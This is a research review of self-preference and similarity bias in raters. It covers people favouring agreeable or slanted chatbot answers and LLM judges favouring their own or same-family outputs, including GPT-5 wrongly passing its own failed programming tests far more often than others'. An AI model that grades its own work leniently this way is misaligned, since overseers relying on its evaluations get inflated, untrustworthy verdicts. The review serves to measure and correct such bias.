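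If this explanation is right, the size of the similarity bias depends on which pair of answers the rater sees. When both answers support the rater's view, the rater may prefer the more informative one. The bias would be larger when one answer contradicts that view, which is also when a correction is most useful.

### Neutral answers and political slant

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put questions on 30 political topics to 24 language models and asked Americans to judge the slant of the answers. The study collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people, who compared answers in pairs, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

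Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as leaning left. Both Democrats and Republicans saw this slant, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Respondents saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models and the weakest in Google's. They saw the second-strongest slant in models from Elon Musk's xAI, even though the company advertises its commitment to unbiased answers.

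The researchers then instructed the models to be neutral. A Google model's answer about the death penalty included strong arguments on both sides and a statement that Americans had reached no consensus. Respondents saw less bias in such answers, rated their quality higher and trusted them more. They were also somewhat more willing to use the models that produced them.

This result doesn't rule out a preference for agreement, because the neutral answers were compared with ordinary answers that most people saw as left-leaning. A neutral answer is closer to a typical Republican's opinions than a left-leaning one, so a Republican would choose it whether they liked agreement or balance. Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived bias most among Republicans. A direct test would offer each person a choice between a neutral answer and one from their own side.

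The Democrats' judgments are more informative because they show that people can recognise a slant towards their own party. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, however, failed to see bias in chatbots that validated them. The task may explain the difference, since a slant is easier to see when comparing two answers to a general question than in a private conversation where the chatbot praises one's own argument. If so, annotators who compare answers side by side may be less susceptible to such a slant than ordinary users who rate a single reply.

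Perceived neutrality is also different from accuracy. Hall told Harrison that people may see a false answer as neutral and a correct one as slanted. Many of the topics, such as the death penalty, depend largely on values, so balance is a reasonable aim. It would be a poor aim when the evidence clearly favours one answer, as it might on whether a vaccine causes a particular disease.

### Beliefs about who is answering

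People also respond to what they have heard about a source. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans each talked with ChatGPT for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. Telling participants that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%, even though the model itself was unchanged.

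This result seems to conflict with the debate experiment, in which people moved further towards assistants that opposed them. But people may react differently when an assistant disagrees with them on one question than when they suspect it sides with the opposing party. They may still think an assistant is honest if it only argues the other side, whereas a warning of party bias gives them a reason to distrust everything it tells them.

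In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed participants identical AI-written replies but told some of them that a person had written the reply. Those participants rated its quality 0.64 points higher on the seven-point scale and their trust in the author's integrity 1.09 points higher on a scale from 0 to 7. This may be because a human author resembles the reader more than a machine does, but readers may also have assumed that a person understands family quarrels better. Although the label affected these ratings, it made no significant difference to how far a supportive reply convinced people that they were in the right.

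### Matching the user's personality and style

In an early study by Nass and Lee, cited by Eder and colleagues, users preferred computer personalities that matched their own. In a later experiment by Ruijten, participants ranked restaurants online with a system that behaved either dominantly or submissively. They rated the system better when its behaviour matched their own dominant or submissive personality, but matching didn't make it more persuasive.

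In the debate experiment, participants did not favour the assistant that matched their own level of extroversion. Introverts and extroverts rated the extroverted assistant about equally, and introverts rated the introverted assistant lower than extroverts did. One explanation is that two quiet partners struggle to keep a conversation going. Participants took an average of 6.25 turns with the extroverted assistant and 5.68 with the introverted one. Users may also have come to regard an outgoing manner as normal for chatbots.

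The result covers one trait in one short conversation. The instructions to be extroverted also raised the model's scores for agreeableness and open-mindedness on a personality test, so the two assistants differed in more than extroversion. A model judge identified the intended personality in 47 of 50 simulated conversations, but it is unclear whether participants noticed it.

Personality is only a rough stand-in for writing style. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, tested style more directly by having a companion chatbot copy how people write. For ten minutes, 162 Americans chatted with a chatbot that either kept a friendly, moderately formal style or adapted to the user's style. Before each adaptive reply, software counted features such as pronouns, articles and prepositions in the user's last five messages and turned the result into an instruction, such as to adopt a casual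 and social tone.

Participants were more satisfied with the fixed style than with the adaptive one, by about a third of a standard deviation, and found the fixed style slightly more personal. They also rated the fixed-style chatbot as more adaptive, at 4.14 out of 5 compared with 3.74 for the chatbot that adapted to them. Brandt and Wang think shifts in style from one reply to the next made the adaptive chatbot seem incoherent.

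The experiment is weaker evidence against a preference for similar prose than it first appears. Averaged over the conversation, the adaptive chatbot's style was no closer to the user's than the fixed style was. The adaptive chatbot's only measured advantage was that its similarity to the user declined less as the conversation went on. The experiment therefore compared a steady style with a changing one, and participants preferred the steady one. It did not test how people would react to a chatbot that wrote like them throughout.

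Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, had language models write texts with and without a sample of an author's prose to imitate. Annotators struggled to tell which text was closer to the author's style. They mostly answered "both" and made a clear choice in no more than 91 of 396 cases. This suggests that the resemblance was hard to see, though a rater can respond to stylistic resemblance without noticing it.

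The imitations may have been poor. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, recognised them less often than it recognised an author's real prose. It identified the personalized text 68% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. When both candidate texts came from human authors writing in the same genre, it picked the one by the right author 81% of the time.

People are better at judging stylistic resemblance when the differences in style are larger. In an experiment for *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026), 24 students read an original post and two rewritten versions, then chose the version that sounded more like the original writer. They chose versions from the method designed to preserve style more often than those from each rival method. They also agreed with one another slightly more often when the two versions differed more in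 style, with a correlation of 0.17. The students were told to judge style and ignore content, but an annotator who is checking facts and usefulness has less attention left for style.

### One's own style or a style everyone likes

If everyone prefers warm, long or polished answers, that preference is not similarity bias. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) compared a friendly chatbot with a terse one that gave the same directions for finding an embassy on a map. Users were more satisfied with the friendly version, and the researchers found no significant evidence that its effect differed between men and women. The friendly version also occasionally offered local tips and repeated instructions when users seemed confused, so tone alone may not explain its advantage.

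In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues independently varied whether a reply supported the user and whether its tone was warm and personal or neutral and machine-like. Each participant read one type of reply. Support for the user raised rated quality, trust and willingness to return, but warmth had no significant overall effect on any of these after correction for multiple tests.

Polished writing also appeals to raters generally. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared human-written texts with versions improved by a language model, and tended to prefer the improved ones, especially for clarity and excitement. They were more divided on trustworthiness and authenticity, with some clearly favouring the human text and others the AI version. Participants who discussed AI writing were mostly negative about it, so their stated attitudes did not match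 the overall pattern of choices.

Raters' differing preferences could come from how each of them writes, but few studies have tested this. A direct test would collect samples of raters' unaided writing and measure whether the answers they choose are closer to their own prose than to other raters' prose. This comparison is needed because most raters may like the same features regardless of how they write.

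Suppose that annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time. If those who write at length choose it 74% of the time and those who write briefly choose it 66%, most of the longer answer's advantage comes from a preference both groups share. Only the eight-point difference between the groups could be evidence that people prefer their own style, and it may instead arise because people who write at length need more detailed answers.

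The nearest evidence comes from people who edited AI text to make it sound like themselves. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), the edited texts were closer to each participant's own unaided writing than to other participants', so people did add something personal. But the edited texts still resembled one another much more than the unaided texts did, by 1.42 standard deviations, because they kept many features of the AI drafts. Participants therefore accepted a good deal of prose that wasn't like their own. They may have overlooked the AI features, found them too laborious to change or preferred them to their own habits.

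## Measuring whether model judges favour their own answers

When the rater is a model, researchers can easily compare its choices with its own writing, because it can answer the same questions as the systems it judges. They can then count how often it chooses its own answers.

The count alone doesn't prove favouritism, because the judge's answers may be better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compares the raw scores ten recent models gave their own answers with those they gave others' answers. On average, Kimi K2.6 scored its own answers 1.09 points higher and GPT-5.5 0.86 points higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

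### Deserved and undeserved votes

To separate merit from bias, researchers need an independent way to decide which answer is better, which they call an oracle. This can be the answer key for a maths problem or a set of tests for a program. For open-ended questions, it is usually a panel of people or other models.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, use the oracle to split a judge's votes for itself into two kinds. A vote is deserved if the judge's answer was better than its rival's and undeserved if it was worse. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the judge's answer was better, d the share of those in which it voted for itself, and u the share of the remaining comparisons in which it voted for itself. The judge's bias is its total rate of voting for itself minus the rate it deserved, which works out as:

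bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − d)

The first term counts undeserved votes and the second counts deserved votes that the judge withheld. Suppose a judge's answer is better in 70 of 100 comparisons. It votes for its own answer in 63 of those 70 and in 12 of the other 30, so a is 0.7, d is 0.9 and u is 0.4. The bias is 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05, because the judge gave itself 75 votes and deserved 70.

If the same judge recognised only 58 of its 70 better answers, it would give itself 70 votes and its bias would be zero, even though 12 of those votes would go to worse answers. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on u, the rate of undeserved votes.

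### When the judge's answer is right, and when it is wrong

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of vote on tasks with checkable answers in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* They tested 11 judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if it picked a different winner each time.

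Models that solved more problems voted for themselves more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three tasks. They were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 in comparisons where exactly one answer was correct.

The strongest models were usually right when they voted for their own answers. When Qwen2.5-72B voted for itself in such a comparison on the maths problems, its answer was the correct one 96.6% of the time. The figure for Llama-3.3-70B was 95.2%, and on the other two tasks the figures for both models were between 81% and 89%.

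However, the same models usually chose their own answer even when it was wrong and the other model's was right. In such cases, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 86% of the time on maths questions and 73% on knowledge questions, compared with 55% and 52% overall.

These findings are compatible because strong models make few mistakes. If a judge's own answer is correct in 95 of 100 comparisons and it always votes for itself without reading either answer, 95% of its votes for itself are deserved, even though it misses all five of its mistakes. A high share of deserved votes is therefore mainly evidence that the judge answers well, and only weak evidence that it can tell good answers from bad.

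On maths and knowledge questions, stronger models were also more likely than weaker ones to vote for their own wrong answers. Chen and colleagues see this as overconfidence. Another possibility is that a strong model fails mainly on hard questions, where a mistake is difficult to spot whoever made it.

### Replacing the judge's mistake with another model's

Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for this second possibility. A judge that got a question wrong may lack the knowledge to grade any answer to it, so it could vote for a wrong answer even if it has no bias towards its own answers.

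They start with a question on which the judge's answer lost to a rival's answer, according to the oracle. They then find a third model whose answer to the same question also lost to that rival. The judge compares the rival's answer with its own answer and, separately, with this replacement. For each comparison, the researchers record the probability that the judge votes for the losing answer, averaged over both orders of presentation. They subtract the replacement's probability from that of the judge's own answer. If several models supplied losing answers, they average the probabilities for those replacements. They then average the differences over all the questions and test whether the result is above zero.

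On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B gave an average of 54% of its vote to its own wrong answers and about 34% to other models' wrong answers. The 20-point difference is the evidence of self-preference. That result comes from only 20 questions, because the model made so few mistakes.

The researchers applied the control to experiments from four earlier studies, covering 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. Only 51% of the original findings remained statistically significant. Judges gave about 39% of their votes to their own wrong answers and 34% to other models' wrong answers, excluding two datasets of news summaries.

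The study's best-known figure, 89.6%, is harder to interpret because its own documents describe it differently. The main text attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, leaving 10.4%. The abstract says that the control "could reduce measurement error by 89.6%". On the conference's web page for *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, the abstract says that the findings that stayed significant cover 89.6% of total self-preference, while the summary for general readers says that 89.6% of reported instances show no sign of genuine self-preference. The results support the main text, because measured self-preference fell by an average of 89.6% across the 50 experiments outside news summaries.

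Even on that reading, the number understates the remaining bias. The fall is measured from the judge's whole rate of voting for its own wrong answers, but an unbiased judge that sometimes makes mistakes would also vote for some of its own wrong answers. The full 39% would remain after the control only if a judge voted for its own wrong answers but never for other models' wrong answers. Comparing the two rates directly is more informative, and shows that a judge's own wrong answers received about 15% more votes than other models' wrong answers.

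The average also combines judges that favour their own answers with judges that favour other models' answers. On MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B gave its own wrong answers 19% of its vote and other models' wrong answers 31%. Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers 65% and other models' wrong answers 42%. Seven of the 11 judges showed significant self-preference on MMLU, compared with two of 11 on maths. The remaining bias tended to be greater in larger models.

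The control also changed which judges looked worst. On programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest rates of voting for its own wrong answers, but that rate exceeded its rate of voting for other models' wrong answers by the widest margin of any judge.

Replacement answers may not be as bad as the ones they replace, because two answers can lose to the same rival even when one is nearly right and the other is nonsense. This may explain the strange result on news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' inferior summaries. The replacements for GPT-4's summaries included some by newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, which may have lost more narrowly. On tasks with checkable answers, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the judge, and got broadly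 similar but less precise results.

For open-ended tasks, Roytburg and colleagues used the majority verdict of three models, taken from *Beyond the Surface*, as the oracle. The three models' chance-corrected agreement with one another was only 0.60 to 0.68.

The control also removes self-agreement. If a judge model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will vote about equally often for its own answer and for another model's identical mistake, so the difference is about zero. Part of what Roytburg and colleagues attribute to uncertainty may therefore be a preference for answers that share the judge's mistaken views. The bias left after the subtraction is closer to a preference for the judge's own reasoning and wording.

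Researchers also disagree about whether judges should write out their reasoning before voting. Chen and colleagues found that writing out the reasoning reduced undeserved votes, and that models trained to reason at length cast the fewest. Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results with the control in place. Reasoning raised Qwen2.5-14B's excess preference for its own wrong maths answers from −3 to 18 points, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's excess preference on MMLU from 10 to −5.

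### Eight judges ranking the same medical answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found a large effect in newer models. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Each model was then shown all eight answers to each question, in random order and without model names, and ranked them from best to worst.

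Their main measure keeps the answer the same and changes the judge:

gap = average place from the seven other judges − place from the answer's own model

If a model ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank it 3.5 on average, the gap is 1.5 places. Averaged over all models and questions, the gap was 1.22 places, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 1.26.

The table compares this measure with two others. The score difference is how much higher a model scored its own answers than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5. The win rate is how often a model ranked its own answer above a competitor's. The average places follow from the win rates and the gaps.

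| Model | Place from other judges | Place from itself | Gap | Score difference | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 | 0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 56.8% |
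| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 has the highest win rate, but the other judges also ranked its answers highest. The two Qwen models usually ranked their own answers below those of other models, but still higher than the other judges ranked them. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower marks than the other judges did but ranked them higher, perhaps because it generally marks strictly.

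The gap is also flawed, because a model whose answers are already near the top can't rank them much higher. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so its gap could hardly have exceeded one place. Its gap of 0.97 is almost the maximum, so it doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 is less biased than Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The average gap was about the same, 1.26 places, when the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without marking criteria. It was smaller in simulated consultations between a model and a patient, ranging from 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

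### What the gap can't show

Having every judge rank the same answer controls for its quality, but there is no independent standard to check the rankings against yet, because physicians have not finished reviewing the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol may be ranking its own answers more accurately than the other seven judges do.

A gap could also come from a legitimate difference in taste. A model that treats brevity as important for busy doctors will write short answers and rank short answers highly, including its own.

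The other judges' self-promotion also inflates the gap. Suppose every judge moves its own answer up by b places from where an impartial judge would put it. The seven other answers in that ranking must move down by b places in total, or b/7 each on average. An answer's own judge therefore places it b too high, and the others place it b/7 too low:

gap = b + b/7 = 8b/7

A gap of 1.22 then means that judges promoted their own answers by about 1.07 places. The remaining 0.15, one eighth of the gap, arises because the other judges promoted their own answers too. Even an impartial judge on this panel would therefore show a gap of about 0.15. The correction would be smaller for answers near the bottom, because an answer drops only when a judge moves its own answer from below it to above it.

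Favouritism between models from the same family can bias the gap in the opposite direction. GPT-5.6 Terra counts as an outside judge of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, and if it favours them, the gap for Sol is too small. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) avoids this by never having judges score their own outputs.

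Comparing a judge with outside judges doesn't always reveal a large bias. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made a similar comparison with Gemma, Llama and Qwen models as judges of feedback on stories, and found small differences. The Qwen judge preferred its own family's feedback 2.78 percentage points less often than the other judges did.

### Whether yes-or-no criteria remove the bias

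Narrower questions might leave judges less room for favouritism than deciding which answer is better overall. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges that check an answer against yes-or-no criteria. Some criteria, from the IFEval benchmark, were instructions that a computer can check, such as writing without commas. Others, from LiveCodeBench, were whether a program would pass a particular test.

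Twelve models answered the prompts and judged all the answers. The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often each judge wrongly marked them as passed. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its average error rate on answers from other model families. A ratio of 1 means the judge was equally lenient to both. A judge that is careless with all answers can still score 1, since carelessness raises both rates.

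On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were statistically significant. GPT-5 wrongly passed 7 of its own 32 failures (22%) and 15% of the failures from other families. Its ratio was 1.47, but with so few failures the confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

The programming results were much more varied, as these five judges show.

| Judge | Own failures wrongly passed | Other families' failures wrongly passed | Ratio |
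|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it rarely missed other models' errors. Its own errors may also have been harder to find. Across the 12 models, those that passed more tests made errors that judges found harder to recognise. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped programs by how accurately all the judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but it fell to zero in the easiest group.

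They also ran a test close to Roytburg's control, using only criteria that both GPT-5 and one comparison model had failed. On programming, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own failure as the other model's, depending on the comparison model. Self-agreement may explain some of this. If GPT-5 misread the task when writing a program, it may misread it in the same way when judging, and its own program will then look correct. Another model's program could fail the same criterion for a reason that GPT-5 recognises.

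GPT-5 also favoured a related model. It was about 12 times as likely to pass failed answers from gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, as failed answers from other model families.

Yes-or-no criteria still produced significantly less bias on IFEval than choosing between two answers, but they were about as biased as asking the judge for a single score. Asking for more reasoning did not help on IFEval either. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort and 1.60 at high effort, with wide margins of error.

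Taking the majority verdict of five judges from different families cut the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to about 4. On IFEval, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Majority voting can't remove mistakes that the judges share, and the five judges tended to wrongly pass the same answers.

Pombal and colleagues also studied HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by people. Many of the criteria require judgment, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five models as the standard. Six judges were significantly more lenient toward their own answers than toward those from other model families, and four were significantly stricter. After the researchers adjusted for general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. Self-preference was stronger in conversations about communication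 and emergency referrals.

### How far the controls explain the disagreement

The results are closer than their headline figures suggest. In a ranking of eight answers, moving up one place means beating one more of seven competitors, so Ansari's gap of 1.22 places means that judges give their own answers about 17 percentage points more wins than the other judges would. An eighth of that gap arises because the other judges promote their own answers, and removing it leaves 15 points. Roytburg and colleagues found an average excess of 5 points, but on MMLU the excess was 19 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23 for Llama-3.3-70B.

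Roytburg's results also agree with Pombal's on tasks that a computer can check. Judges in Roytburg's experiments voted for their own wrong answers about 1.15 times as often as for other models' wrong answers, and Pombal's 12 ratios on IFEval average 1.14. The large ratios for OpenAI's models on programming are exceptions, which averaging over many judges would hide.

Much of the remaining difference between Ansari's and Roytburg's results probably comes from their controls. Roytburg and colleagues keep the judge and the question the same and change the answer, so any belief of the judge's that both wrong answers reflect cancels out. Ansari and colleagues keep the answer the same and change the judge, so the same belief adds to the gap between judges whenever the others don't hold it. Beliefs and standards are likely to matter more in medical advice than in maths, because a medical question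 may have several defensible answers.

The kind of task probably matters too. In Roytburg's experiments, the proportional fall was 99% on maths, 79% on general instructions and 68% on questions about common falsehoods. Ansari's judges had to rank eight open-ended answers without ties, so even a slight preference could decide the order of two answers of similar quality.

Ansari's models are also newer and more capable than most of Roytburg's, and Roytburg and colleagues found that more bias remained in larger models after their control. But the two studies differ in models, tasks and controls, so we can't tell from their results how much each difference contributes. Once physicians have graded the medical answers, researchers could run Roytburg's control on Ansari's data by comparing where GPT-5.6 Sol ranks its own poor answers with where it ranks other models' equally poor answers to the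 same questions.

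## What leads a model judge to favour text like its own

Some judges still favour their own answers after these controls. Choosing a remedy requires knowing the cause of this bias, which its size doesn't reveal. If a judge responds to wording rather than authors' names, for example, rewriting the answers may help but hiding the names won't. Researchers have tested whether judges recognise their own text, prefer predictable wording, prefer their own style, or respond to a claim about who the author is.

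### Recognising its own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models could recognise their own news summaries. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise articles that also had human-written summaries, then showed each model one of its own summaries next to one from another source. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people.

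The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained them a little further) on summaries of 500 articles, along with the correct answers about who wrote them. Both models then recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference rose roughly linearly with the ability to recognise their own summaries.

Better self-recognition may not be what raised the models' preference for their own text, because fine-tuning also made them more confident in their choices. Panickssery and colleagues trained other versions on tasks unrelated to authorship, such as judging length or counting vowels, and found the same relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. They see this as evidence that the link isn't a side effect of training on authorship. But we would also expect this result if practice at any such task makes a model more decisive.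 A model that leans slightly towards its own summary, both when asked which one it wrote and when asked which is better, would then lean strongly towards it in both cases, without one preference causing the other.

When judging individual summaries, models tended to prefer those they recognised as their own, but training them to recognise more did not always strengthen this link. On one dataset, the correlation between recognition and preference rose from 0.41 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 and fell from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama 2. Llama 2's verdicts are a poor guide to its preferences, since swapping the order of the two summaries reversed 89% of them. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference.

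### Predictable wording

A judge could also favour its own text without identifying the author. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, so its own answers consist largely of words it considers likely. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(log p1 + log p2 + … + log pN) / N)

Here N is the number of words, and p1, p2 and so on are the probabilities that the model gives to each word based on the words before it. (Models work with tokens, which can be parts of words.) Suppose a judge gives the words in a three-word answer probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means that, on average, the judge's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. If each word had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10.

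Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared model judges with human voters on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. They grouped the pairs by how much the two answers differed in perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. Four of the six judges, including Vicuna-13B, favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For these four, it made little difference whether they had written the answer themselves. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that models favour their own answers because those answers tend to be familiar to them.

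The main gap in this evidence is that the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which showed the strongest self-preference of the eight models tested. They later found that newer Llama models also favoured predictable text, but the dataset contained none of their answers, so the researchers couldn't test how these models rate their own answers.

GPT-4's self-preference may also be smaller than it looks. GPT-4 agreed with human voters in 94.5% of the 1,960 comparisons where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of the 278 where they preferred the other answer. Wataoka and colleagues treat this 52-point difference as the bias, but voters' mistakes could account for much of it.

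Suppose GPT-4's answer is truly better in 90 of 100 comparisons, and voters choose wrongly 10% of the time. They will be right in 81 of their 82 votes for GPT-4, but in only nine of their 18 votes against it. A perfect judge would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 50% of the votes against it, so its measured bias would be 49 points.

*Who Judges Matters* has newer evidence on familiarity, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families to 194 prompts. Answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in their own family than from the other three judges, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Answers were also more predictable to the judge from their own family, with a typical perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for answers from other families.

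The estimated preference for answers from a judge's own model family shrank by 61% when a statistical analysis controlled for how predictable each answer was to the judge, in addition to quality and length. This doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, because similar training could make an answer both more predictable to a judge and closer to what that judge rates highly. Settling this would take an experiment that changes how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

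### Rewriting the style

*Beyond the Surface* comes closer to such an experiment. It measures bias as the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer, minus the share in which a panel of other models picks that answer. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same new style, either "attractive" or humorous. The researchers removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel so that it wouldn't assess its own prose.

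| Judge | New style | Bias before rewriting | Bias after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |

The large drop for Llama-3.1-8B is less relevant because few people would choose this version as a judge. It is a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions, and it needed two worked examples to produce verdicts. In another comparison, its bias was 25.6 points, compared with 0.2 for the version trained to follow instructions. The two Qwen models are more realistic choices, but the larger one's bias changed by only 0.8 points, or four verdicts out of 500.

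Rewriting changes more than style. A single rewriter may correct errors or polish the weaker answer, bringing the two answers closer in quality. The researchers checked that the meaning stayed similar, but such a check can miss a corrected date or a deleted caveat. The new wording is also probably less predictable to the judge and harder for it to recognise as its own. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wording matters, but it can't separate the effect of style from the effects of familiarity and recognition. These may partly overlap, since a model's style may be what makes its text predictable and recognisable.

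Some bias remained after the rewriting, so content probably matters too. This is consistent with self-agreement, since a model that judges a false claim to be true will still do so after another model rewrites the claim in a humorous style.

### Being told who wrote it

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tests judges on text that none of them wrote. Ten recent models each made 30 sets by choosing 20 sentences at a time from a ready-made list of 200, which described possible events, characters, settings and styles for a story. All ten then scored the 300 sets from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. The models' choices still differed enough that a simple classifier could tell which of the ten had chosen a set 50.7% of the time.

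When the judges didn't know who had chosen a set, they scored their own sets 0.18 points higher on average, after adjustment for set quality and judge strictness. The difference fell to 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly every set similar scores. An analysis that kept all ten judges but let the effect differ between them found no significant self-preference on average. It also found large differences between judges, so an average near zero doesn't mean that each judge was impartial.

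The paper treats this as evidence against familiarity as the cause, because a judge's own choices should be the most familiar to it. But they need not be if familiarity means low perplexity, which depends on which words are used and in what order. The judges had not written the sentences, and the researchers shuffled them before each rating.

The researchers next paired sets that a judge had scored almost equally, one its own and one by another model. They showed the judge each set twice, labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false. Sets scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's, while the real author made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under their own label, but the labels affected them in different ways. The table compares five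 judges' labelled scores with their earlier blind scores.

| Judge | Change when labelled as its own | Change when labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | Not significant |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.5 | Not significant | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

The effect also appeared, though smaller, when the models judged full research proposals. Proposals labelled as the judge's own scored 0.20 points higher overall on a 1-to-10 scale. They scored higher for novelty and excitement but 0.12 points lower for feasibility.

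Panickssery and colleagues had earlier swapped the labels on their news summaries. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then favoured the summary labelled as their own, but on the other the swap made no clear difference.

Labels may also affect scores through the reputation of the source they name. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* describes earlier experiments in which judges, including Gemini, gave lower scores to text labelled as Gemini's, while text labelled as Claude's received higher scores. In other work it describes, judges trusted experts most, then people in general, then language models. Part of the penalty for "another language model" may therefore reflect lower trust in machine-written work. People seem to react similarly, as Cheng's second experiment found when it credited AI-written replies to a person.

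Authorship labels can't explain self-preference in blind comparisons, such as the rankings of medical answers. They matter more in systems that ask a model to review "your previous answer", because that wording identifies the judge as the author.

### Models with shared training

A model judge can be biased even when none of its own answers are in the comparison. If a developer trains a small model on examples written by GPT, the small model learns to write like GPT. If the developer then asks GPT to compare that model with a rival, any preference GPT has for its own text may help the small model.

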